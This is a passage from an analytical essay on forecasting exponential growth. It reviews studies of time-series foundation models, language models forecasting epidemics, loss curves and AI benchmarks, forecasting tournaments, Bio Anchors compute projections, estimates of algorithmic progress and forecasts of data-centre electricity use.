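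To separate some of these causes, Ghoroghchian and colleagues trained Chronos-2 further on 100,000 exponential series. Its percentage error on new exponential series fell by more than half, and its volatility ratio improved by a similar amount. Rescaling therefore does not make exponential growth impossible to forecast, at least in this model, and the original training data seem to be the more important cause. The result is encouraging, but the further training gave the model an advantage because the test series were also exponential.

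Training on all 28 processes at once reduced the typical percentage error by only about 5%, and the error relative to simple baselines by only 1% to 2%. The model improved on some patterns at the expense of others. Ghoroghchian and colleagues suspect that its architecture cannot learn so many simple patterns together, though they say longer or different training might help.

I would not read too much into these small gains, because 15 of the 28 processes are random. The model can learn little more about those 15 unless it also receives a copy that runs ahead, which limits how much a typical error can fall.

 

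### When caution pays

*Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win* (Cherif, 2026) measured how closely generative foundation models follow a trend. Cherif generated series with a known trend, added noise and a seasonal pattern, and divided the slope of each 24-step forecast by the true slope. A ratio of 1 means the slope is correct, and 0 means the forecast is flat. The small version of Chronos-Bolt scored 0.80 on linear trends and 0.36 on exponential ones. Exponential smoothing, a classical method, scored 1.02 on linear trends and 0.98 on exponential ones. Despite its name, the version tested extends a straight line.

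The last of these figures is surprising, because a straight line should fall short of an exponential curve. It suggests that Cherif's exponential curves bent very little over the 24 steps. If so, Chronos-Bolt scored low because it failed even to continue the current slope, let alone project compounding growth.

Statisticians call this kind of caution shrinkage, and it is often sensible. Suppose that the true slope is b, and that noise gives the estimated slope a random error with variance v. If the forecast uses only a share c of the estimated slope, the expected squared error of the slope is

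(1 − c)² × b² + c² × v,

which is smallest when c = b²/(b² + v). When the noise is as large as the trend, so that v equals b², the best share is one half, and using it halves the expected squared error. When v is only 1% of b², the best share is 99%, and a model that still uses one half gives up half of a perfectly clear trend.

Cherif's results on real data fit this pattern. Across 36 series, Chronos-Bolt had the lowest average error of any method. It won on 78% of the series with weaker trends, where its average error was about 40% below that of exponential smoothing. On the series with stronger trends, it won on only 44%, and its advantage over exponential smoothing was no longer statistically significant. For monthly milk production, one of the most strongly trended series, its error was over 60% higher than that of exponential smoothing.

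The study covers only small versions of two Chronos models, and newer models may be less prone to flattening linear trends. *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes, 2026) tested Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM-2.5 on random walks with a steady upward or downward drift. Chronos-2 preserved the drift well, while TimesFM-2.5 forecast a drift closer to zero. The paper did not test exponential series, but together with SimpleTimeBench its results suggest that Chronos-2 has largely overcome the flattening problem for linear trends but not for exponential ones.

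### Taking logarithms

An old remedy is to take the logarithm of the series before forecasting and convert the result back afterwards. The logarithm of an exponential series is a straight line, which the model can then continue. Ansari and colleagues suggested this for the first Chronos in 2024.

Taking logarithms helps only if the model extends straight lines well. Chronos-Bolt continued linear trends at 80% of their slope. In the earlier example, a quantity that doubles every seven months grows 380-fold in five years. A model that followed 80% of the slope of its logarithms would forecast 380^0.8, or about 116-fold growth. This is the same error as a β of 0.8 in the psychologists' formula for human forecasts. The forecast is still far better than the roughly 7-fold growth predicted by extending the original numbers in a straight line at their latest slope.

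However, someone must first decide that the process is exponential. Suppose sales rise by 10 units a year, from 100 to 200 over a decade. A linear forecast for the end of the next decade is 300. A forecaster who takes logarithms and extends the average growth rate will assume sales double every decade and predict 400.

Taking logarithms of every series can make forecasts less accurate. Malla and Hu (2026), in *Do stationarity transformations improve time series forecasts?*, applied ten treatments to artificial series from 18 processes and forecast them with five conventional models. Always taking logarithms raised the average error from 1.98 to 2.23, where 1 is the error of a naive one-step forecast. None of the processes was a plain exponential, so the test shows the harm of using logarithms where they are unsuitable, but not how much they help with exponential series.

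Transforming the data can also make foundation models less accurate. In *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?*, Padilha, de Mattos Neto and Cruz (2026) tested a version of Chronos-2, trained only on synthetic data, on about 29,000 real series. When they applied the Box-Cox transformation (a family of adjustments that includes the logarithm) to every series, the model's error rose from 2.29 to 2.56. Choosing the best combination of adjustments for each series reduced the error of all 11 models they tested, but they made this choice with hindsight.

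Converting forecasts back from logarithms can also magnify errors. An error of 0.3 in a base-10 logarithm roughly doubles or halves the forecast, and an error of 1 makes it wrong by a factor of ten.

A forecaster without hindsight can hide the last part of the known series, forecast it with and without logarithms, and keep whichever method does better. In Malla and Hu's experiment, choosing among treatments this way reduced the average error to 1.51, the lowest of any strategy they compared. But they warn that it is unreliable for a single short series, because the hidden part may be unrepresentative. Many measures of AI progress are short series, with only a few years of data.

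Even a successful test on hidden data gives little information about when growth will end. If the series is the early part of an S-shaped curve, a model fitted to logarithms may pass the test and still produce forecasts that are much too high. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) reports this kind of overestimation in language models. The more capable ones extrapolated simulated epidemics more aggressively, and their forecasts were worse when infections peaked and declined. Forecasters therefore need to know what drives the growth, as well as the numbers, to choose between a cautious forecast and an exponential one.

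## Language models asked to predict AI progress

Forecasting models such as Chronos-2 take only numbers as input. A language model can also use a description of what the numbers measure, and it may have learned about the subject in training. This could help a great deal with forecasting AI progress, where the hard part is often judging whether a trend will last. Researchers have tested whether language models can solve puzzles with a stated growth rate, continue a series of numbers, and judge how good particular AI systems are. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

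### Growth puzzles

Suppose a colony of bats doubles every day and fills its cave after 60 days. The cave is half full on day 59, but many people answer day 30 because they treat the growth as linear. A study published in 2023 tested ten OpenAI language models on 150 trick questions. Fifty involved exponential growth that is easy to mistake for linear growth, and the rest used other arithmetic tricks. The table combines the results for all 150 questions.

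| Who answered | Correct | Fell into the trap |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 (its most capable version) | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

The oldest models mostly gave nonsensical answers. As models improved, they at first fell into the traps more often than people do, and then almost stopped. ChatGPT-4 usually wrote out its reasoning, but it still got 88% right when told to give only the shortest possible answer.

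Models were scoring near the maximum on these puzzles by 2023, so the puzzles are no longer useful for comparing current models. They were also an easy test of compounding, because the answer to every exponential puzzle was the total time minus one unit. GPT-3 went from 12% to 92% correct on them after seeing seven solved examples, but it could have learned to subtract one without learning anything about growth.

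### Continuing a series of numbers

When a puzzle does not state the growth rate, a forecaster has to infer it from data. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave language models a forecasting experiment that economists had designed for people. The models saw a chart of 40 values from a process of the form

x(t) = ρ × x(t − 1) + noise,

where ρ, the persistence, lies between 0 and 1. With ρ at 0.8, the best forecast for the next value is 80% of the current one, and the best forecast five steps ahead is 0.8^5, or 33%, of it. Bini and colleagues worked out which ρ the models' forecasts implied and compared it with the true one.

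The larger models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) made nearly correct forecasts one step ahead. Their forecasts five steps ahead implied too much persistence, which is also the usual human error. Giving the models the exact formula did not help, and it made their one-step forecasts worse.

The contrast between short and long range may come partly from the method. Bini and colleagues calculate persistence from a five-step forecast by estimating what share of the current value the forecast retains and taking the fifth root. If the true persistence (ρ) is 0, the forecast should retain nothing. If it retains 3% by mistake, the implied persistence is the fifth root of 0.03, or about 0.5, while the same error in a one-step forecast would imply only 0.03. In any case, none of these series grows exponentially, and the models date from 2023 and 2024.

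Nobody seems to have repeated Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiment directly on current language models. In the closest test, *Is Capability a Liability?* gave models 60 unlabelled numbers from the rising phase of each of 50 simulated epidemics. The models then forecast up to 210 steps ahead, by which time a public-health intervention had brought infections down. Across 27 models, the rank correlation between a model's Epoch Capabilities Index and the accuracy of its forecasts was −0.62, so more capable models tended to do worse. On series that grew linearly before a similar drop, the correlation was +0.61.

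The more capable models extrapolated the epidemics too aggressively, roughly the opposite of what Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants did. Models gave a range of likely values, and the more capable ones erred mainly in the upper part, raising the top of the range in line with the trend while leaving the bottom about where it was.

To address the objection that they had chosen series that were going to turn down, the researchers also used 1,339 measles seasons in American states from 1928 to 1962, without selecting for severity. More capable models were more accurate two weeks ahead (a correlation of +0.64 between capability and accuracy) but less accurate twenty weeks ahead, when many outbreaks had peaked (−0.41).

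Telling the models what the data described helped only sometimes. When the researchers named the country and start date of COVID-19 series, more capable models became the better forecasters. Naming the episode made no difference for hyperinflation, although the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 checks. Output from Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, but the model still followed the trend, and its central forecasts were about seven million times too high.

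Yes-or-no questions can hide large forecasting errors. In a simulated strategy game, more capable models were better at judging whether a quantity would pass a threshold, but worse at forecasting the quantity itself over the longest period. If someone asks whether AI systems will reach a time horizon of 24 hours by a certain date, a model that forecasts 30 hours and one that forecasts 3,000 may both answer yes. If the true figure turns out to be 28 hours, both answers are correct, though the second model's forecast was about a hundred times too high.

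### Predicting training runs

AI developers also need forecasts for individual training runs. While a model trains, they track its loss, a measure of its prediction errors, to decide whether the run is worth finishing. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested whether language models can make this judgement. They showed 11 language models the first 20% of the loss curve from each of 682 real training runs, along with the run's settings, a description and excerpts of the code. The models then predicted the loss at eight later points.

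Zhao and colleagues compared each forecast with the simplest possible one, which repeats the last observed value. Their skill score is

S = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of repeating the last value),

with the ratio averaged geometrically over runs. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast no better than repeating the last value scores 0.

| Type of run | Best language model | Best curve-fitting method |
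|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (initial training on large amounts of text) | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by reward) | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs that individuals and groups had posted online | 0.31 | 0.07 |

On the smooth loss curves of pretraining, the best language model was barely ahead of the best curve-fitting method, which was given no information about the experiment. The time-series models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5, scored at most 0.46 on these curves. The language models' advantage was much larger on noisy reward curves. Part of it came from the description of the experiment, which raised Claude Opus 5's score on reinforcement learning from 0.33 to 0.43. Not every language model had this advantage. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best on fine-tuning but scored −0.15 on reinforcement learning, worse than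 repeating the last value.

A smaller experiment gives better evidence that the models' predictions draw on knowledge of training. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that froze part of the network. The change took effect only after the first 20% of the run, so the loss curves shown to the predicting models contained no trace of it. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 picked the run with the lower final loss in all 36 pairs. Picking the run with the lower loss where the visible curves ended was right in 46% of pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted an effect of 0.098 units of loss, quite close to the actual 0.116.

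Showing GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of three related runs cut its error on loss curves by 39%, but letting the models write code and search the literature made little difference on most runs and multiplied the cost. None of the methods reliably predicted which runs would fail.

This is impressive, but it is weak evidence that language models can forecast AI progress. The loss in a training run normally falls quickly and then flattens, so a good forecaster of a single run has to expect diminishing gains. AI capabilities have grown across many such runs, each with more computing power or better algorithms than the last.

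Zhao and colleagues also used progress curves closer to AI research itself, which track the best score an AI agent has reached so far while working on a research task. These curves rise in steps, with long flat stretches where the language models predicted gains that did not come. For single runs, neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Opus 5 made more accurate predictions than repeating the last value would have. When they saw the early part of several runs on the same task, they ranked tasks fairly well by how much improvement was still to come, with a rank correlation of about 0.7.

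### Benchmark scores before and after the training cutoff

To judge how fast AI is advancing, a model needs to know how good existing systems are. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 an AI system's name, developer and release date, along with a few sample questions from a benchmark, and asked it to estimate what share of the benchmark's questions the system would answer correctly. The prompt included some solved examples, but no results from the benchmarks in the main test.

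On seven benchmarks with at least 25 systems each, the estimates explained between 50% and 89% of the true differences between systems. Shan and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon ranked the higher-scoring of two systems first in 77% to 80% of pairs, while always choosing the newer system was right for 64%. In a separate comparison, Claude did practically as well with only the system's name as with the full description.

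All of these systems were released before the models' training cutoffs. For systems released after the cutoffs, the advantage shrank or disappeared. The table shows the percentage of pairs each model ordered correctly minus the percentage ordered correctly by always choosing the newer system. The rows use different data and weightings, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

| Model making the estimates | Systems released before its cutoff | Systems released after its cutoff |
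|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +16 | −7 |
| GPT-4.1 | +14 | +3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +16 | +8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | +10 | +7 |

Missing knowledge probably explains only part of the drop. Shan and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that ordered systems by features such as developer, release date and version number. Its accuracy fell about as much as Claude's, which suggests that the newer systems were harder to order in general. Claude's remaining advantage came from ranking systems by Anthropic and OpenAI against those of other developers. Within either group, Claude did no better than ordering by release date. On eight benchmarks released after Claude's cutoff, it was only 2 points better than ordering by release date, and the 90% interval for the difference included zero.

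Most of these results concern the order of systems and the gaps between them, so they could not show whether a model underestimates the whole frontier. If Claude had put every new system 20 points too low, its order and the share of differences it explained would have been the same. A small pilot did measure absolute levels, using 13 estimates for systems released from June 2026 on. Claude's typical error was 30 percentage points, compared with 32 for guessing 50% every time. The pilot is too small to show much, but this kind of test is more relevant to recognising growth.

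### Out-of-date knowledge

Unless a language model searches for something newer, its information about the frontier dates from its training cutoff at the latest. The lag formula, 2^(L/d), gives the size of the error, where L is the age of the information and d is the doubling time. Claude Opus 5.5 has a training cutoff of June 2026, so its information is six months old in December 2026. In those six months, the longest time horizon will have grown 1.8-fold if it doubles every 7 months, or 3.3-fold if it doubles every 105 days. For GPT-4.1, with a cutoff of June 2024, the corresponding factors are about 20 and more than 400.

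The real lag is probably somewhat longer, because people keep writing about an AI system for years after its release. At the cutoff, there is therefore much less text about the newest systems than about older ones.

The lag also affects forecasts. Suppose that in December 2026, someone asks a model with a June 2026 cutoff to forecast the longest time horizon for December 2027. The model should extrapolate 18 months from its last data point, which gives 5.9-fold growth at a doubling time of 7 months. If it extrapolates only 12 months, it will predict 3.3-fold growth, and its forecast will be too low by the same factor of 1.8. The model can correct for this if it is told today's date. Letting it search for newer measurements is better still, though the lag then depends on the age of the newest one it finds.

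Some evidence suggests that models expect progress to come later than it does. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) asked six models when particular scientific advances would be published. For advances after each model's cutoff, all six gave dates that were too late on average. GPT-5.4's dates were 9.5 months late, Claude Sonnet 4.5's almost 13 months and GPT-4o's 36 months. For example, GPT-5.4 expected one finding about opioid receptors to be published in November 2029, but it came out in December 2025.

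However, the choice of advances makes late predictions likely even from a good forecaster. Wu and colleagues could only include advances published by March 2026. GPT-5.4's cutoff is August 2025, so if it picks a date after its cutoff, it can be at most about six months too early but any number of years too late. The data also leave out advances that GPT-5.4 would have expected in early 2026 but that have still not happened. Early cutoffs do not explain the late predictions well, since Llama 3.3 has nearly as early a cutoff as GPT-4o but was only 5 months late. The test covers eight scientific disciplines, so its averages may not hold for AI.

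### Why pretended ignorance is not a fair test

It is hard to test a current model's forecasts on past AI progress because the model has already read about that progress. If a researcher told it to imagine that it is January 2023, asked how good AI will be in 2025, and compared the answer with what happened, the model could have relied on what it had read about 2025.

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such knowledge affects forecasts. They gave nine models 477 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and told them to use only what anyone could have known before 2023. Some questions had resolved before every model's cutoff and some after. They graded the answers with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering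 50% scores 0.25.

If the models could fully ignore what they knew, they would do equally well on questions about events before and after their cutoffs. Without the instruction to ignore it, they did much better on the earlier events. The instruction closed only 48% of this gap.

The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. GPT-5.1, whose cutoff is September 2024, had a Brier score of 0.204, while DeepSeek-V3.2, whose cutoff is a few months later, scored 0.136 (lower is better). On questions that came after both cutoffs, DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse than GPT-5.1.

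Models' reasoning does not reliably reveal whether they are using knowledge from after the pretended date. Nearly 99% of the reasoning by models trained to reason contained no reference to later events, yet these models showed a larger gap than the others. The instruction also worked much less well for politics than for business, perhaps because political events get more coverage. Major AI releases are also widely covered, so a model that pretends to be in 2023 and predicts rapid AI progress may be remembering that progress. The test cannot show whether the model would have predicted it without that knowledge.

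Using only events after the cutoff is much better, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that stated cutoffs are unreliable. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 gave the date of a November 2023 meeting once the researchers told it that its cutoff was later, though it could have guessed the date from earlier news.

The choice of questions can also give away answers. For example, a test from 2026 might ask whether AI will prove a certain theorem before 2030. If the test includes only questions that have already been resolved, the answer must be yes, because a no couldn't be confirmed until 2030. Paleka and colleagues counted at least 10% of the questions in one dataset as trivial for this reason.

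Finally, a model may copy human forecasts. People began betting in May 2023 on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model with access to these bets could match their accuracy without independently assessing AI progress.

### Forecasting tournaments

Live tournaments avoid most of these problems because nobody knows the answers yet. Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which developers enter bots that use language models to research questions and give probabilities. In spring 2026, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions. It also compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of professional forecasters.

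*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that professional forecasters led the bots by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. The bots were 11 points behind in the third quarter of 2024, then 9, then 18, and 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Extending that short trend would have misled a forecaster into expecting a wider gap, but by spring 2026 the bots were only about one point behind. The questions change every season, so some of this movement is noise. The best individual forecasters are still human, and four of the ten professionals scored higher than every bot in the summer.

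The Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots, shows a similar improvement. In spring 2026, a bot based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants, but *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that only 54 of them had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. The bot ranked below average among those 54. A more specialised AI system from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that by 20 August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. AFP later reported that AI systems had finished first and second, the first time an AI had won the Cup.

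De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, and now thinks they are close. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) notes that people who extrapolate trend lines had long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. That forecast looks good so far, and people could make it from the trend in test scores alone, without a theory of how the bots would improve.

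These results do not measure how well the bots forecast AI in particular. Metaculus included AI among its spring topics, but the overall scores combine it with all the other topics.

Even that score would hardly test for exponential growth bias, because the questions resolve within a few months. A quantity that doubles every 7 months grows 1.49-fold in four months, while a straight-line forecast from its initial slope gives 1.40-fold growth, only 6% less. If the quantity doubles every 105 days, the straight-line forecast is 19% too low after four months. The error becomes large only over periods longer than a one-season tournament can cover.

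## Forecasts of the computing power and electricity used for AI

Small errors in a growth rate matter most in forecasts that span decades. Probably the most influential such forecast for AI is "Bio Anchors", a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra. It gave 2053 as the median date for transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did). Most forecasts now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Cotra built the forecast from separate growth rates, so others could later check which were wrong.

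### How Bio Anchors arrived at a date

Cotra treated computing power as the main bottleneck to AI progress, as Epoch AI explains in a visual guide to the report. For each future year, she compared two quantities:

available compute = spending on the largest training run × operations per dollar

required compute = operations needed with 2020 algorithms / gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2020

The chance that transformative AI is possible by a given year is the chance that the available compute exceeds the required compute.

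Nobody knew how many operations would be needed, so Cotra used several guesses from biology, the "anchors" of the title. She based some on the computing power of the human brain, and the highest on all the computation in animal brains over the history of evolution. She then weighted the guesses and combined them into one probability distribution.

Critics attacked the anchors most, but Astral Codex Ten argues that they mattered little, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result.

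The growth rates mattered far more. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train, and the forecast required about twelve orders of magnitude more. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, this increase takes 12 / log10(g) years. At 3.6-fold growth a year, roughly what Cotra expected at first, it would take 22 years, until the early 2040s. Her date was later because she expected growth to slow. She assumed that from 2025, spending on the largest training run and operations per dollar would each double only every two and a half years.

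### The 2025 report card

In 2025, John Crox compared the growth rates behind such forecasts with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Crox was mainly checking a 2023 model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which used similar inputs to Cotra's. The first two columns of figures below come from Astral Codex Ten's account of the comparison, except for the forecast for physical compute, which is 3.6 divided by 1.3.

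| Factor | Forecast yearly growth | Observed yearly growth | Shortfall after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold | 3.5-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold | 65-fold |
| Effective compute (the product) | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold | 230-fold |

Physical compute is the product of spending, operations per dollar and the length of training runs. Cotra and Davidson forecast the first two fairly accurately, so they more or less predicted the boom in data centres. They left out the length of training runs, which was increasing.

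When a forecast multiplies several growth factors, their errors multiply too. If three annual growth factors are each too low by a factor of 1.3, their product is too low by a factor of 2.2 after one year and 51 after five. If one of the three is instead too high by the same factor, the product is too low by a factor of only 3.7 after five years. Cotra and Davidson were unlucky that their errors mostly went in the same direction. They expected effective compute to grow roughly 600-fold over five years, but the observed rate gives about 140,000-fold growth.

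This was not exponential growth bias, because both models compounded correctly. The rates were wrong, above all the one for algorithms.

Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) expected only $35 million for 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, cost about $400 million to train. By that estimate, Cotra's figure was 2.5 times too high and the superforecasters' was more than ten times too low.

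### Why the estimate for algorithms was so low

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown on image recognition. They found that a 2019 program could match the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 program, with about 44 times fewer operations. The computation required had halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency each year.

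Cotra then lowered this figure to about 1.3-fold. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a narrow test such as image recognition, but not on a transformative system that does not exist yet. She also reasoned that such a system might need progress on several separate problems at once.

The adjustment explains only about a third of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, and the rest was already in the data. Astral Codex Ten points to later research in which the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varied tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was an easy task with little room left for improvement, while frontier models had much more.

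The next table shows how much depends on this one number. It estimates when effective compute will have grown by twelve orders of magnitude since 2020, assuming that physical compute grows 2.8-fold a year until 2025 and then slows as Cotra expected. The calculation is much simpler than Cotra's model, but it comes within a few years of her median.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Basis | Year reached |
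|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Cotra's estimate | 2051 |
| 1.7-fold | Image recognition, without her adjustment | 2043 |
| 3-fold | The report card | 2035 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 2031 |

A single wrong input can therefore move the date by 16 years or more. The blogger Nostalgebraist had warned that Cotra's complicated model might depend on only one or two parameters, and mentioned algorithmic progress only in passing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the model was overconfident because it used single values for such parameters instead of distributions. In hindsight, Hobbhahn's objection looks like the most useful criticism. Cotra's model gave a less than 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast, and using a range of 1.3-fold to 3-fold for algorithmic progress would have raised that chance considerably.

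Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method because he expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. That has not clearly happened, though he was right that a forecast of 2050 was too late.

### Davidson's model and the corrected dates

Davidson's report for the foundation Open Philanthropy kept the central idea of Bio Anchors but added feedback. As AI becomes more useful, companies invest more in it, and AI systems take over some of the work of improving chips and algorithms. This moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

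Davidson's model thus gave a date ten years earlier, although its growth inputs were still much too low. Crox later corrected the interactive version of the model, which had given about 2040 for AI that could automate the whole economy. Crox estimated that effective compute in that version grew only about 2.5-fold a year, against about 12-fold in reality, an even wider gap than in the table above.

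Correcting the growth rates moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also judged that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. In Davidson's model, this implied that full automation would need about 2 × 10^32 effective operations, not 10^36. Lowering this requirement alone moved the date to 2032, and the two changes together moved it to 2028. After allowing for a slowdown in compute growth and for more cautious scenarios, Crox settled on an average of 2030.

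Astral Codex Ten attributes the 2030 date to the corrected growth rates, but they account for only about half of the change. The other half depends on a much less certain judgement, since Crox thought that anything from 1% to 10% of research tasks was plausible. One can check the growth rates against data, but not the required compute, at least until someone builds the system.

### How fast algorithms improve

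The report card's figure of 3-fold a year for algorithms is already out of date. The estimate by Ho and colleagues is about 6-fold, and their method shows why it is so uncertain. They assume that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F through

C = k × log F + b,

where k measures how much capability extra compute buys and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. They then calculated b for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. With an average k of 0.168, the compute needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor of

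e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The three families of Meta models give very different answers.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly efficiency gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

A low k raises the estimate in two ways. If extra compute adds little capability, better algorithms must explain more of the improvement, and each unit of improvement is also equivalent to more compute. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no good reason to leave it out. The estimate of k is based on only twelve models, four from each family. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the best algorithms at each point in time instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9-fold a year.

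They also had to assume that k is the same at every scale, which may be wrong. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the hypothetical example of a design that activates only part of a network for each input, saving 10% of the compute in a small training run but making a large one four times as efficient. If many improvements work like this, small experiments will understate progress at the frontier. Some of the gain that analysts credit to algorithms would also disappear if training runs stopped growing.

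The sixfold estimate implies 30-fold yearly growth in effective compute, which is 2.8 times the 10.7-fold growth in Crox's report card. The gap between these two figures is almost as large as the factor of 3 by which Cotra and Davidson's forecasts fell short of the report card's figure. Their forecasts were certainly too low, but nobody can say precisely by how much.

### Overestimates of training compute

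Outsiders have also made the opposite error of overestimating how much compute AI companies used. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on the company's training runs in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which was mainly a response to an OpenAI proposal for limiting the pace of progress. He wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan concluded that algorithmic progress had outpaced the growth of compute and that outsiders had long overestimated the cost of the biggest models.

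Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made the same disclosure that day. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that some of the models had used far less than 10^26 operations. Some laws use that figure as a threshold.

Anthropic had previously corrected the business professor Ethan Mollick, telling him that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not count as a 10^26-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Mollick reported this in a note he added to an article about the model, which is quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog.

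*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) raised the disclosure on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov, an outside estimator, replied that he had put the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10^26 operations but now thinks the true number may be about a quarter of that. Part of the difference is that he had assumed Anthropic trained with 8-bit numbers. He now suspects it used 16-bit numbers, with which the same chips perform only about half as many operations in the same time. He also halved his estimate of the hardware, from the equivalent of about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to about 25,000.

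Analysts who overestimate growth in training compute can underestimate algorithmic progress as a result. Suppose they correctly measure 30-fold yearly growth in effective compute, and divide it into 5-fold growth in training compute and a 6-fold gain from algorithms. If their estimate of the newest models' compute is four times too high after five years of growth, training compute actually grew 5 / 4^(1/5), or 3.8-fold, a year, and the gain from algorithms must be 7.9-fold. The total is the same, but a forecaster who expects money or chips to run out would draw a different conclusion from the corrected split.

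Ho and colleagues attribute about 0.3 (range 0.1 to 0.5) of the frontier's yearly gain of 0.55 capability units to algorithms, or a little over half. Kaplan's view that algorithms have dominated fits the upper part of that range. Some of Kaplan's evidence comes from OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which predicted text almost equally well after their initial training, yet o3 scored 149 to GPT-4o's 127 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as Faisal reports. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning after the initial training. That method was new, but it also takes compute, so only part of the gain can be credited to algorithms.

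Anthropic's disclosure covers "most" of its models, and Nesov thinks the largest, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26 operations. McCandlish also believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals. If so, outsiders may have overestimated compute by more for Claude than for other companies' models. This is hard to check because the other leading developers mostly keep their figures secret.

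### Electricity

Forecasts of electricity use have erred in both directions too, and American data centres are the clearest example. In 2007, the US Environmental Protection Agency told Congress that servers and data centres had used about 61 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) in 2006, twice as much as in 2000. It expected them to use more than 100 terawatt-hours by 2011 if trends continued. But in 2016, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that consumption had risen only 4% between 2010 and 2014, to 70 terawatt-hours, and projected 73 for 2020.

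The 2016 forecast was too low, whereas the 2007 forecast had been too high. The laboratory's 2024 report put consumption at 76 terawatt-hours in 2018, already above the level projected for 2020, and at 176 in 2023. The 2016 forecast had extended a plateau just before AI servers helped to end it, much as the 2007 forecast had extended a period of fast growth just before it ended.

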